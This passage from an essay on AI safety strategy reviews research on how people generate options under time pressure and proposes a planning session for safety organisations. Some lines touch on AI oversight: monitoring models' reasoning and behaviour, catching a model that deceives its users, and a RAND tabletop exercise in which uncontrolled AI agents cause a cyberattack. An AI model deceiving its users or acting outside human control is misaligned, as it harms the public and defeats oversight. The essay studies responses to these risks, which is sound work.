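| 2028, if people only leave out slow strategies | 24 | 6 | 25% |
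| 2028, if their thinking also narrows | 24 | 4 | 17% |

A drop from nine to six would not be concerning, because people in both groups would have found a quarter of what was worth finding, but a drop to four would suggest unjustified narrowing.

An even simpler test would look only at strategies worth considering under all three versions, such as persuading insurers to demand safety evidence. No assigned date would be a good reason to leave these out. The 2028 group should even have slightly more time for them, because it has fewer slow strategies to write down.

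The narrowing hypothesis predicts that the 2028 group would list the fewest of these shared strategies. If Greenblatt is right that a near date helps people think concretely, the 2028 group might list more than the 2040 group. If Ord is right that taking long timelines seriously broadens people's sense of what could work, the group with the broad distribution should list more than the 2028 group. Participants' records of the ideas they rejected would show whether they had never thought of a missing strategy or had dismissed it without a good reason.

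To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, the study would need about 64 people in each of its three groups, or 192 in total. The researchers could reduce this number by first having everyone list solutions to an unrelated problem, to measure how many ideas each person usually produces. If scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.6, about 41 people per group would be enough.

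Supposing that AI will arrive in 2028 is different from believing it. Someone who privately expects it in 2027 might feel no calmer when asked to imagine 2040. The researchers should therefore record participants' own timelines, have them read a good argument for their assigned date, and check whether the effect was larger in people who found the argument convincing. Even if 45 minutes of imagining a date had no effect, years of real belief might still narrow people's thinking.

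A second session a week later, with some people working in groups of three, would test whether the missing strategies appear once people have had time to think and talk. The researchers could also ask several organisations to repeat the exercise every few months using their own timelines, so that there would be lists from before the next event like METR's assessment. The researchers could not assign that event at random, but they would be studying people who really believed they had less time.

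## Experiments on methods for producing more options

An organisation can look for missing options without knowing whether short timelines made it miss them. Psychologists have tested several methods for helping people think of more options, and some popular ones are much less effective than their reputation suggests. An organisation that expects short timelines needs a method that works under time pressure and produces different kinds of options instead of variations on one. The method should also lead to better decisions, but in most of the experiments researchers only counted or rated the ideas.

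### What people miss when nobody hurries them

*Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes an experiment that Gettys's laboratory based on the parking shortage at the University of Oklahoma in the early 1980s. Students imagined that they represented their classmates on the parking committee and wrote down every solution that came to mind, good or bad, with no time limit. The researchers pooled the answers, sorted them into distinct ideas, and had other people estimate how useful each idea would be.

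The typical student listed about 11 actions, but only two or three were good enough to be serious candidates. The pool contained at least 25 ideas that good. Nearly two-thirds of the students suggested a high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was covering at the time. Only 7% thought of the highest-rated idea, improving the local trolley and bus services. On average, each student found 1.2 of the ten best ideas, and the car park accounted for half of that.

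Planning one car park doesn't require 25 good ideas, so the students' lists may have been better than this comparison implies. The best idea in the pool was rated 100, and the high-rise car park 77.5. Suppose the chances of a student thinking of each were independent, and that anyone who missed both still had an idea worth about 50. The best idea on an average list would then be worth about 70. By that estimate, students who relied on their own lists would lose about 30% of the achievable value, a serious loss but much smaller than missing nine-tenths of the good ideas might suggest.

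In a second experiment, the researchers paid some students up to $1 for each good idea and others 50 cents for every idea, but neither group did significantly better than students who received no bonus. The students typically guessed that they had missed about three good solutions, when they had missed more than 20.

Gettys found much the same when students tried to help a penniless Canadian friend find somewhere to live, and reports that Pitz, Sachs and Heerboth had similar results. The finding is therefore fairly solid for students facing practical problems. A short list of strategies suggests time pressure only if the same people, or comparable people, would list more strategies with more time.

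*The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems* reports three experiments in which people listed options for realistic problems. Their first options tended to be good but similar to one another, while later ones were more varied but worse, so telling people to keep listing options helps less than one might hope. The pattern resembles the one behind Take The First, the athletes' rule of thumb.

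Average quality matters less when an organisation can choose which ideas to carry out. Ten poor suggestions do little harm if the eleventh is excellent and people can reject the others quickly. The experiments also relied on automated analysis of the wording, including how positive it sounded, and an option that sounds good can still fail. They are better evidence that later ideas differ from earlier ones than that people should stop generating ideas sooner.

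### Prompts and a second look

Many of the Oklahoma students already knew enough to find the solutions they missed. Only about 10% suggested painting the parking lines closer together to take advantage of smaller cars, although fitting more things into a space by packing them closely is a familiar idea. Gettys and his colleagues therefore waited until students said they could think of nothing else, then gave them prompts. Some students received general approaches, such as finding more parking without building more spaces. Others received specific examples of the same approaches, such as repainting the lines.

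| | Before general prompts | Gain | Before specific examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of solution, out of 6 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Distinct solutions, out of 40 | 8.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Score for the range and usefulness of the list | 440 | 172 | 397 | 65 |

The general prompts raised the score by 39% and the specific examples by 16%. Students who saw an example mostly offered small variations on it. Someone who wants colleagues to think more broadly about AI safety should therefore ask "who besides governments could make AI companies more careful?" before suggesting an answer such as insurers.

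Such prompts would probably help less with AI safety than they did in the experiment. The researchers had already collected solutions from many people, so they knew which approaches were worth suggesting. Nobody has a comparable list of good strategies for making AI safe, and people writing prompts can only suggest approaches they have thought of.

People can partly get around this by listing everything they want a decision to achieve, then taking each objective in turn and asking what would help to achieve it. *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) examined this use of objectives as prompts in five studies of important personal decisions. *Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (Siebert, 2016) found that experience and prompting with objectives both had highly significant effects on people's ability to create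 alternatives. The effect of prompting is encouraging for AI safety, where nobody has much experience of the problem.

But objectives can also be too narrow. An organisation whose stated objective is "publish better interpretability research" will think of ways to do that, whereas "make it easier to catch a model that is deceiving its users" would bring in monitoring, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Colleagues may also disagree about what their organisation is for, while a personal decision belongs to one person.

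Returning to a problem later also helps, though mostly with details. Gettys asked students to return for a second session on the parking problem. Before that session, one group received brief training in analysing shortages, practised on a problem about famine, and used the same approach to sort their earlier ideas. Another group memorised their earlier ideas, and a third simply started again.

| Group | Kinds of solution found at first, out of 6 | New kinds found later | Share of missing kinds recovered |
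|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4.0 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Memorising | 4.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| No preparation | 3.7 | 0.7 | 30% |

The students with no preparation spent most of their time on variations of old ideas, such as more places to put a car park. The trained students thought more about using existing spaces better and reducing the number of people who needed to park. They did not find significantly more kinds of solution than the students who memorised their lists, so some of the benefit may have come from just looking carefully at what they already had.

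These results bear on whether early gaps in a list persist. The students with no preparation recovered somewhat after a break, but they largely continued along the same lines. An organisation that revisits its strategy the same way every month may get a longer list of the same kinds of project.

Nobody rushed the students in these experiments, which limits what the results show about working under pressure. A general prompt takes only a moment to read, so a busy team could use one. Training takes longer and would be harder to fit in after an alarming forecast, so an organisation would do better to arrange it beforehand.

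### Writing ideas down before the meeting

Experiments on brainstorming usually compare a group that talks with a *nominal group*, the same number of people working separately and then combining their lists. The talking groups generally produce fewer ideas and worse ones, and the loss is greater in larger groups. These results are close to the opposite of what Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, wrote in 1957, which was that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

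Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, ran four experiments to find out why brainstorming groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. They tested whether people leave the work to others, worry about what others think of their ideas, or lose ideas while waiting to speak. In the first experiment, people produced more when they expected to be assessed individually instead of as a group, but working alone or together still affected how much they produced. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), a review of three decades of research, concludes that the major cause is having to take turns. Psychologists have disputed how much social pressure also contributes. Having people write down their ideas separately removes most of both problems, so an organisation can benefit without knowing which matters more.

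The Oklahoma laboratory measured the quality of the lists as well as their length. In one task, people learned which courses a student had taken and listed the student's possible majors. Gettys calculated the chance that a list contained the correct major. It was 34% for individuals, 43% for groups of four who talked, and 54% for the combined lists of four people who had worked alone. A perfect list would have reached 91%. Four people who talked did about as well as 1.8 people whose separate lists were combined.

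On the parking problem, two people who talked did not do significantly better than one person alone. If the students' ideas were independent, combining separate lists from four students would have produced about 3.1 of the ten best ideas, compared with 1.2 for one student, and combining ten lists would have produced 5.3. Colleagues at an AI safety organisation would gain less from combining their lists, because they read the same papers and often have similar training.

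Sutton and Hargadon (1996), in *Brainstorming Groups in Context*, argue that researchers are wrong to judge brainstorming mainly by how efficiently it produces ideas. They studied a product design firm and considered why organisations hold brainstorming meetings. A meeting may, for example, help people learn what their colleagues know or build support for a plan they must carry out together. These benefits are a good reason to keep holding meetings, which can still start with ten minutes of silent writing.

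Writing ideas down before discussing them also suits groups that are short of time. Six people can all write for ten minutes at once, but if they took turns speaking, each would get less than two minutes. The experiments do not show whether the group would then choose a better plan. Someone still has to compare the ideas, and a longer list takes longer to assess.

An organisation could also choose who writes its list of options. People who did exceptionally well on tests of *divergent thinking*, such as naming many unusual uses for an everyday object, were the only exception to the poor results in Gettys's experiments. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, from the same laboratory, examines this because the earlier results came from ordinary college students. Graduate students scored about twice as high as undergraduates on the tests, and the best of them listed nearly everything in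 the pooled lists. They did just as well on a problem where their expertise should not have helped. Graduate students differ from undergraduates in many other ways, so something other than divergent thinking may explain their results. But AI safety organisations employ many people with advanced degrees, and their unhurried lists may be better than the Oklahoma undergraduates' lists.

### Starting from a different idea

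The first idea a group hears can affect which other ideas it thinks of. In another experiment that Gettys describes, people tried to identify a place after learning that most visitors stay only briefly, that it has unusual smells, and that it opens only during business hours. Some also heard one suggestion. Those who heard "bakery" tended to think of other pleasant places, such as a restaurant or a flower shop, while those who heard "dump" were more likely to think of a chemical plant or a public toilet.

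A common kind of suggestion made little difference to people's lists of places, because they would have thought along those lines anyway. An unusual suggestion changed the lists much more and led people to consider more kinds of place. An AI safety team that opens its meeting with the research project everyone expects may therefore lose little, but it misses an easy chance to widen the discussion. It could open with a proposal from outside its usual field, as long as it goes on to discuss other ideas.

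The researchers also tested a remedy that takes a few seconds. They asked people to name a place that fitted the same facts "for another reason". Among those who managed this, the effect of the first suggestion almost disappeared. Those people may have been more flexible thinkers to begin with, so the instruction might help others less.

Two more elaborate methods build disagreement into the discussion. In *devil's advocacy*, someone criticizes the proposed plan. In *dialectical inquiry*, someone also develops a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. For instance, if a team's plan assumes that governments won't act before transformative AI arrives, the rival plan would assume that they will.

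*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, which reports an experiment where people produced alternative strategies for a company, says that early research on these methods had conflicting results. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, give a more favourable account of the research up to then, concluding that both methods improve group performance compared with relying on experts' advice without any conflict.

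This evidence comes closer than the brainstorming experiments to showing better decisions, because it concerns how well groups decide and not just how many ideas they have. But the comparison groups received one recommendation from their experts and never argued about it, which left them plenty of room to improve. Many small organisations work this way, with a director who circulates a plan for comments, and they would probably benefit from either method. A team that already compares several strategies might gain much less.

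Devil's advocacy is also better suited to finding weaknesses than to finding options. A successful critic may leave the group with no plan. Dialectical inquiry produces at least one alternative, but it is the opposite of the original plan, and the best strategy may have nothing to do with the assumption on which the two plans differ.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its project has already failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, the team collects the reasons one at a time, and the leader uses them to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in a 2007 article, *Performing a project premortem*.

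*The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, points out that people in a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington gave about 30% more reasons for an event if they imagined it had already happened, but that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. The study therefore does not support the claim, which Klein's article attributes to it, that imagining this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons. Treating the event as certain mattered most, and placing it in the past made less difference.

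Later experiments offer better evidence. *The premortem* describes one by Gallop and Bischoff, who randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan for adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo and to recommend changes. Experts judged that the premortem teams identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than the brainstorming teams did, and recommended better changes. The plan came from a real project, and the premortem teams were more likely to foresee problems that the original planners had missed.

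The study had only about 20 teams, though, and brainstorming is a weak baseline. Klein's version of the premortem also has people write alone before they talk. If the premortem teams did this, that might explain why they did better, and imagining failure may have added little. A fairer test would have both groups write alone first.

At least some evidence supports using the premortem under time pressure. Teams drawn from 52 army cadets carried out six field exercises with limited time, using a premortem in half and a standard military method of checking plans in the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less on one approach, and neither planning nor execution took longer. The exercises were short and practical, so the result is more relevant to a rushed meeting than to three years of strategic work.

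It is less clear that people act on the problems they identify. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams at the start of a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail and 16.7 ways to reduce those risks. A main worry was that the games were too complex, yet few teams simplified their designs. Teams looked for ways to rescue the original plan even when they suspected it was too ambitious.

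In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) found a possible reason for such inaction. In four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they put more of the blame on things they could not control, such as luck or the weather, and did no more to improve their results.

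An AI safety team could make the same mistake. "AI arrived sooner than we expected" and "the government ignored us" are plausible reasons for failure, but neither helps the team decide what to do next. The participants in these studies worked on their own goals, so a team with a leader who must revise the plan might do better. *The premortem* also describes an experiment in which Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing disadvantages did, but their confidence also recovered most once they had thought of solutions. That recovery is reasonable if the solutions work, but if they don't, a team may feel that it has dealt with the problem when it hasn't.

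The larger weakness of premortems for finding overlooked strategies is that participants consider why one plan might fail, so most of their answers will be repairs to that plan. The method suits an organisation that has chosen a strategy and wants to carry it out well, but it is an indirect way to discover that a quite different strategy would be better.

### Asking a computer for ideas

Computers helped people extend their lists long before language models existed. For a task in which people guessed students' majors from their courses, Gettys and his colleagues asked many people which majors each course brought to mind and stored the answers. When someone later worked on a combination of courses, the computer displayed the majors that had been linked to several of them. People made their own lists first, then added any of the computer's suggestions they found convincing.

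The aid raised the chance that an ordinary student's list contained the right answer from 48% to 57%. For the university's curriculum advisers, it raised the chance from 51% to 60%. The computer's list alone would have been as good as the combined one, because people had thought of almost nothing useful that wasn't already on it. Even experts benefited from seeing others' ideas, because recognising a good idea is easier than recalling it.

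A language model can play a similar role, since it has learned from the writing of many people. It can also respond to new problems, which the Oklahoma program could not. But the old experiment had a right answer to check each list against. People can tell whether a suggested AI safety strategy is plausible, but they have to wait years to learn whether it was good.

The same laboratory also tested the effect of showing people suggestions while they are still thinking. Pairs of students worked on the parking problem in separate rooms, and each saw the other's ideas on a screen. The researchers told them the ideas came from an experimental AI program. These students listed 41% more actions than pairs who worked separately without seeing each other's ideas. However, about two-thirds of the extra actions were minor elaborations of the other person's ideas, and the quality and range of the lists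 improved by only about 7%, which was not statistically significant.

A modern model would offer better ideas than another undergraduate, so it might help much more. The experiment still suggests that the number of ideas listed is a poor measure of AI assistance, because people can feel productive while adding detail to suggestions that all take the same approach.

People and language models also seem to search for options differently. *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs* compared the series of options that people and a language model gave for open-ended problems, measuring how similar the options were in meaning. People typically give their best options first and their most unusual ones last. The model showed some of the same broad patterns but moved through the options differently. If models in general differ from people in this way, using both could produce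 a wider range of options than using either alone. The comparison dates from 2024, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence about current ones.

A model that helps each organisation could still make the field's thinking narrower, because many organisations would receive the same suggestions. Suppose ten organisations each have a 20% chance of thinking of a particular good strategy without help. A model they all use has a 25% chance of suggesting it, and it gives everyone the same list. If staff read the model's suggestions before thinking for themselves, their own chance of finding the strategy falls to 10%, since they spend their time elaborating on what they read. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects can pull apart:

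| Way of working | Chance that a given organisation finds the strategy | Chance that at least one of the ten does |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 20% | 89% |
| Ask the model first | 33% | 74% |
| List ideas first, then ask the model | 40% | 92% |

If organisations ask the model first, each is more likely to find the strategy, but the field as a whole is more likely to miss it. No organisation would notice the loss, because its own list would have improved. Organisations can avoid this problem by listing their own ideas before asking the model, as the Oklahoma researchers had people do with their aid.

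The order matters most when people are in a hurry, because they are then most tempted to start with the model's list. Organisations that ask the same model a broad question, such as "how can we make AI safe by 2028?", will probably get some of the same suggestions. The order would matter less if they used different models or described their situations in enough detail to get different suggestions.

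## Planning methods an AI safety organisation could use

An organisation that has settled on one date for transformative AI may never ask what it would do if the date were different. Several planning methods make people consider more than one future, and some AI safety groups already use them. Almost nobody has measured whether these methods lead people to think of more options.

### Scenario planning

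In *scenario planning*, people describe several possible futures and judge their plans against each one. Government agencies in the United States and France began doing this in the 1950s, for decisions whose effects would last decades. Shell took it up in the late 1960s, and other firms became interested after Shell responded well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies reported using it.

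These companies had little evidence that scenario planning worked. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues searched for experiments on whether it affects managers' judgement and found only three, all with students, as they report in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). They then ran workshops at three American transport agencies, where experts assessed possible investments in ports, railways and roads over the next 30 years.

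In the first two workshops, each expert rated the investments beforehand, after discussing one scenario, and again after hearing how the investments had fared in the other scenarios. Between the first and last ratings, the experts changed 55% of their judgements in one workshop and 69% in the other. In the second workshop, their average confidence was 81% both before and after.

When experts changed their minds about an investment after discussing one scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time if their group had found it useful in that scenario, and 31% of the time if the group had found it wasteful. But the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful, so their changes of mind were bound to match the group's finding to some extent.

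In the third workshop, 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. The share of answers favouring the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%. Each expert gave 13 answers, so the result is less certain than if the 351 answers had come from 351 different people.

None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed everyone's advice. A day of discussion with colleagues might have changed as many minds without any scenarios. The agencies also supplied the investments, so the results don't show whether scenarios help people think of new ones. Phadnis and colleagues did not test whether the method still works when a decision is urgent, which matters most for an organisation with short timelines.

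### Scenarios for AI

Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends scenario planning to people working on AI governance because experts and forecasters have both made unreliable predictions about AI. Planners choose a few uncertain features of the future, such as when transformative AI arrives, and combine their possible values into scenarios. The economist Anton Korinek, for example, varied only the arrival date and considered three scenarios: AGI in about 5 years, AGI in about 20 years, and business as usual. Combining each of these with three levels of difficulty for making AI safe would give nine scenarios.

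The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as features are added. Convergence Analysis describes one set of 14 features with more than 15 million combinations, which the set's creators reduced to four scenarios using a computer and a survey of experts. Considering each feature separately is easier but can mislead. For example, someone might generally prefer advanced AI to arrive later, but prefer it to arrive early if making it safe turned out to be easy.

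Building scenarios well takes time that a small organisation may not have. CFG, a European think tank, worked on its five scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Other groups can use these scenarios, which appear in CFG's *The future of AI* and range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion.

Convergence Analysis also notes that people have published much less about how the world might avoid a catastrophe than about how one might happen. An organisation with only a list of dangers knows what to prevent but not what to work towards. The AI Futures Project has since written a description of success, called Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it starts from a future like the one in *AI 2027*, then describes the best course of action the group can think of and what would happen if people took it.

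### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants play roles such as minister or company executive and respond to events in an unfolding scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise at the research organisation RAND. Participants played senior American officials facing a huge cyberattack, and later learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had caused it.

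The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They wanted better ways to identify the attacker and a detailed response plan written in advance. An AI safety organisation could use the same exercise to ask what people in a crisis would wish somebody had prepared. But the players discussed courses of action that their imaginary staff had already drawn up, so the exercise tested how they chose among options more than how they came up with them.

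Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* describes an exercise adapted from one about *AI 2027*. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played four rounds in three hours. The game produced some options, such as preparing for large donations from AI company employees who suddenly become rich. One participant said the animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared", and another concluded they had a "rapidly closing window" to influence the future.

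The game's design may largely explain the second conclusion. The scenario began in January 2029, and American companies developed AGI after the second round, so slow campaigns had no time to work. Every run also ended with the United States and China close to war. Players who see the same fast ending each time could end up considering fewer possible futures than before.

Time pressure is often part of the purpose of tabletop exercises. *Rehearsing the future* recommends them partly because they make people use their judgement in time-sensitive situations. That is good practice for a crisis, but the detectives who only believed they had less time listed fewer hypotheses. An organisation looking for new strategies should therefore have people list options before the exercise starts and leave time afterwards to add more.

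### Plans for short timelines and emergencies

An organisation can also plan in detail for a single scenario. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027 and would follow his plan, provided that the plan caused a delay of no more than three months. He proposed measures such as keeping models' written reasoning readable, monitoring their behaviour, and protecting them from theft. He considered these measures far from sufficient and suggested a prize for better plans.

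Hobbhahn found that writing the plan helped him set priorities and notice that some security measures take years to develop, so companies must start on them before they seem necessary. But the plan relied on technical work at AI companies. A commenter pointed out that it assumed governments would not react in time, which excluded work on persuading them to act. The commenter suggested a second plan based on the opposite assumption, and Hobbhahn said he would love to see one.

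Hobbhahn's plan illustrates a risk of planning for one date. Governments can sometimes act within two years, so the government options missing from the plan could have suited his own timeline. He stated his assumptions openly and did not present the plan as a complete list, but a reader who treated it as one would have overlooked this whole category of work.

Other people want to prepare for a *warning shot*, an AI failure that is alarming enough to change politics but leaves people able to respond. They propose writing a playbook that settles in advance who will explain the event to the public, who will brief officials and which policies to recommend. People could then think of options calmly and have them ready when they need to act quickly.

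Kulveit and Leech (2022), in *Case for emergency response teams*, wanted to go further and recruit 30 to 50 reservists who would train together for one or two weeks a year and could switch to emergency work at two days' notice. Kulveit and Leech based this on their experience advising governments during the COVID pandemic, when they thought their team would have been much more effective if it had trained together beforehand. By October 2022 they had seed funding and 50 candidates. *ALERT*, a later funding proposal, said that earlier projects had sought a large budget and failed to get it. It asked for a smaller sum to start with.

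A playbook is useful only if an event makes people willing to follow it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. An organisation should therefore not save its best proposals for one.

### A planning session for ten people

None of these exercises was designed to correct for the effects of feeling short of time. The session below is meant to do that by combining scenarios with methods for producing more options. The organisation and all its numbers are invented.

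The organisation has ten staff and tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. It thinks there is a 15% chance of transformative AI within one year, 50% within three, 65% within five and 75% within eight. Its favourite strategy is to test new models before AI companies start using them internally.

Staff first write down individually what they want the organisation to achieve. After discussion, the group replaces the goal "publish more test results" with the broader "make it harder to use or sell a dangerous model".

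Each person then lists options for worlds in which transformative AI arrives in 2, 8 and 20 years, spending 15 minutes on each. Some people start with the 20-year list, so that the nearest date does not shape everyone's first ideas. Every option must include a first step, because people tend to be vague about the distant future.

The group next imagines that AI companies have refused to let it test their models, which rules out the favourite strategy. Before anyone speaks, each person writes down what they would do instead. This produces six new options, including testing models that anyone can download.

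Two people merge the lists. The ten staff wrote 140 entries on their first three lists, but these contain only 34 distinct options, so the total is now 40. Three people then estimate how long each option would take to pay off and how much it would be worth if it were in time, counting the organisation's weakest current project as 1 point. Only now does anyone discount the options for lateness:

| Option | Where it came from | Full value | Years to pay off | Chance of being in time | Expected value |
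|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test new models before companies use them internally | 2-year list | 3 | 1 | 85% | 2.6 |
| Lend two staff to a government testing body | 2-year list | 2 | 1 | 85% | 1.7 |
| Persuade insurers to demand safety evidence | 8-year list | 4 | 3 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Set up a training institute for testers | 8-year list | 2.5 | 5 | 35% | 0.9 |
| Help design an international inspection agency | 20-year list | 6 | 8 | 25% | 1.5 |
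| Found a university department | 20-year list | 3 | 8 | 25% | 0.8 |
| Test models that anyone can download | Favourite ruled out | 2 | 1 | 85% | 1.7 |

The organisation keeps options worth at least 1 point. The inspection agency would probably come too late, but it still meets the threshold because it would be so valuable if it came in time. A group that ruled out every option that would take longer than its median timeline of three years would have rejected the agency.

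| Where the option came from | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 2-year list only | 11 | 9 |
| 8-year list only | 9 | 4 |
| 20-year list only | 6 | 1 |
| More than one list | 8 | 5 |
| Favourite ruled out | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 23 |

The group then looks for smaller, faster versions of the 17 options it dropped. It cannot found a university department in time, but it could teach a short course at an existing department within a year. The course would be worth 1.5 points, or 1.3 after the discount. Two other dropped options have faster versions, which brings the total to 26 options. The group picks the eight most promising and has one person spend a day examining each.

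| Step | Person-hours | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on objectives | 7.5 | Experiments on personal decisions |
| List options alone for three dates | 7.5 | Experiments for listing alone; inference for the dates |
| Rule out the favourite | 5 | Inference from experiments that asked people for a second answer |
| Merge the lists | 6 | Experiments on combining separate lists |
| Estimate values and apply the filter | 6 | Arithmetic; inference for leaving it until last |
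| Look for faster versions | 10 | Inference |
| Examine eight options for a day each | 64 | Search models |
| Total | 106 | |

Using three dates is the most speculative step. Ord's argument that politics could be very different by 2035 is a good reason to expect new ideas from the later dates, but no experiment has tested whether they produce any. If no idea on the 8-year and 20-year lists passes the filter or suggests a faster version, the organisation could leave those lists out next time.

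Nobody has tested the whole session either. Methods that work separately may add little when combined, since ruling out the favourite option might produce the same ideas as imagining a later date.

### What the session costs

The session takes 106 hours, about a quarter of one week's work for ten people. That is less than 0.2% of their time over three years, so even a one in fifty chance of finding a strategy that is 10% better would roughly make up for the time spent. Delay is a bigger risk than the hours used. The steps fit into a week, but a group that keeps asking for more analysis could easily take three months, so it should set a date for the decision before it starts.

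A list of 40 options may also convince people that they have thought of everything. The Oklahoma students missed far more good solutions than they realised. The organisation can check for this by asking an outsider to write a separate list. If the outsider thinks of 12 options and only six are among the organisation's 40, the organisation has probably found about half of the options it could have. That estimate is too high if the outsider thinks much like the staff.

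A ten-person organisation that finds 26 worthwhile options would usually do better to pursue two or three than to try them all. Split evenly, its staff could give each option less than half a person's time, which is too little for most projects. It could publish the remaining options in case another organisation is better placed to take them up.

The group may also list alternatives without seriously considering them. After discussing one scenario in the first two transport workshops, the experts changed about 36% of the judgements they had been most certain of, compared with roughly three quarters of the others. The gap is partly because someone who is already certain cannot become more so. But it suggests that such a session may have the least effect on the favourite strategy, which most needs testing. The director could say beforehand what would persuade her to change course, and ask someone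 who doubts the favourite to examine its strongest rival.

### When to skip it

An organisation should skip the session when it already knows how to do the task well. The session also takes too much time for small decisions. If a project would take two people a month, 106 hours of planning would equal a third of the project's working hours.

If a decision is due within days, the group could spend half an hour on a shorter version. Everyone writes options alone for ten minutes. The group then rules out the favourite, writes for another ten minutes, and compares the best few options. In an emergency it has already planned for, the group should follow the plan unless the facts have changed.

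The session is also pointless if nobody can act on the result, for instance because a grant commits the organisation to its current work for another year. In that case, the organisation would do better to hold the session before it applies for the next grant.
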